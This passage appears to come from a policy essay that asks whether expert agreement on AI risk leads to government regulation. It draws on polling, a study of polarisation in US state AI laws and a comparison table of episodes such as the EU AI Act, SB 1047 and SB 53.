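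Public opinion does not seem to be the main obstacle. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. A message about expert agreement could raise that support further without changing the president's mind.

Members of Congress also disagreed about matters on which AI researchers have no special knowledge. WPXI reports that they had not decided whether a federal law should override state laws. Lau and colleagues add that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. A unanimous report on the dangers of AI would not settle that dispute.

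In early December, Congress seemed closer to restricting exports of AI chips to China than to regulating AI safety. Leaders of both parties supported adding export limits to the annual defence bill after a scandal over a suspected Chinese agent's ties to the head of Nvidia. Amodei also supported the limits, but rivalry with China and the scandal explain their support in Congress better than scientists' views on catastrophe do.

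Rivalry with China has also been an argument against slowing AI down. ArcaMax notes that Cruz was already describing AI as a race with China in 2016, before the recent warnings and the disagreement about them. Ten years later, he was among the senators negotiating a safety bill. Politicians who want to win the race can still support some safety rules, especially if rivals have to follow them too.

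### How AI became a party issue

If AI safety becomes a dispute between political parties, officials may judge experts by the party they appear to help. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how this began in American states. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 responded. They also examined the debates over four AI measures that became law between 2019 and 2022.

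At first, the two parties agreed on general aims. Among the legislators who responded, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed more about methods. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred less formal government oversight.

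The four debates show how the way a problem is described can divide legislators along party lines. In Idaho, a Republican proposed a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Its supporters first talked about racial bias, and some legislators objected. The sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and concentrated on letting the public inspect it. The legislature passed the new version unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law on telling job applicants when a company used AI to assess their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans opposed a requirement that some employers report applicants' race.

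Two debates in Colorado come closest to a test of expert advice. In 2021 legislators considered a bill on discrimination by AI in insurance pricing. Insurance and business groups opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed with the parties on opposite sides. The next year six academics testified on a bill to restrict the use of facial recognition by police and schools, and all of them supported it. That bill won some Republican votes, including votes from legislators who had strongly opposed the insurance bill.

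United experts may have helped to win those votes, but the two bills differed in other ways. The facial recognition bill limited what public bodies could buy, while the insurance bill regulated private companies. Police organisations were divided over facial recognition, and one of the two opposing witnesses came from a young company with little experience of lobbying. The comparison is between hearings with and without academics, so it doesn't show what happens when academics disagree.

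Industry influence sometimes advanced regulation. In Idaho, a trade association for bail insurers helped draft a bill regulating software that would have let more defendants go free without bail, because its members would have lost business. Companies threatened by AI can provide the political support that scientists lack.

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a light disclosure rule because it let companies keep using AI, while Democrats could treat it as a first step towards stricter law. When parties support a rule for different reasons (an "incompletely theorised agreement"), their agreement can fail once someone proposes the next step. The FRONTIER Act may be an example. In November 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting it to leave stricter state laws in force and to require audits of AI systems that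 help build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not accepted the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she might proceed without him.

Fewer than 2% of the legislators invited to join the study took part, and all four measures became law, so the study cannot show how often party conflict kills a bill. Other evidence suggests that the division between the parties has not become fixed everywhere. Among local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues, the gap between the parties in support for regulation fell from 32 percentage points in 2022 to 16 in 2023. In November 2026, members of both parties formed a group on AI safety in the House of Representatives. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* criticizes both parties for wanting more rules and says they differ mainly over whether to target the technology or the people who misuse it.

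### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | What experts advised jointly | Where experts divided | What governments did | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | Size of the risk and what to do | Bletchley declaration, plus a binding American order, later revoked | ChatGPT's sudden success |
| EU AI Act, 2021–24 | No single joint recommendation | Catastrophic risk | Adopted a binding law | A process that began before the warnings |
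| SB 1047, 2024 | Nothing on which the camps agreed | Whether to pass the bill | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it | Industry pressure |
| SB 53, 2025 | Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Size of the risk | Adopted a binding law | Lower cost to companies |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Ban development until there is consensus on safety | Whether a ban is justified | No federal ban by December 2026 | Competition with China and Trump's opposition |
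| Limits on particular models, 2026 | No joint request | Not a public dispute among scientists | Restricted two companies' releases | Security concerns and existing powers |
| Calls to pace AI, 2026 | Build the means to slow development | Whether the alarm is justified | Voluntary accord | Trump's opposition and the election calendar |

SB 53 fits the weak form of the claim best, because the governor rejected a bill that divided scientists, then signed SB 53, which followed an expert group's advice. The superintelligence statement also fits, since scientists did not agree on a ban and no ban was enacted. However, a ban on the main project of several very rich companies would have been unlikely even with more agreement.

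The EU AI Act and the limits on particular models contradict the strong form, because governments adopted binding measures without a consensus. SB 1047 is a mixed case, since the legislature passed it despite divided advice, but that division may have contributed to the governor's veto. The calls to pace AI do not refute either form, because neither implies that agreement is enough. They do show that even the leaders of rival companies can ask for more control and get only a voluntary accord.

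Even if these episodes fitted the claim better, there are too few of them to show that consensus caused action. Suppose experts were united in three of seven independent episodes, and governments took binding action in three of the seven. If consensus made no difference, the three actions could fall among the episodes in 35 equally likely ways. All three would fall in the episodes with united experts in only one of those ways, or about 3% of the time, so that result would be fairly strong evidence for the claim. But if just one action fell in one of the other four episodes, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance in 13 of the 35 ways, or 37% of the time.

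The real episodes are also far from independent. Hinton and Bengio appear in most of them, several took place under the same president, and each warning changed how people heard the next. Deciding which experts were united also takes judgement. Researchers would reach different totals depending on whether they counted the pacing letter as consensus or as the view of a single camp.

State legislatures offer a larger sample. According to Hatz and colleagues, American state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, and 14 became law. Researchers could record which experts testified on each bill and whether they agreed, then compare the 14 that passed with the 177 that did not.
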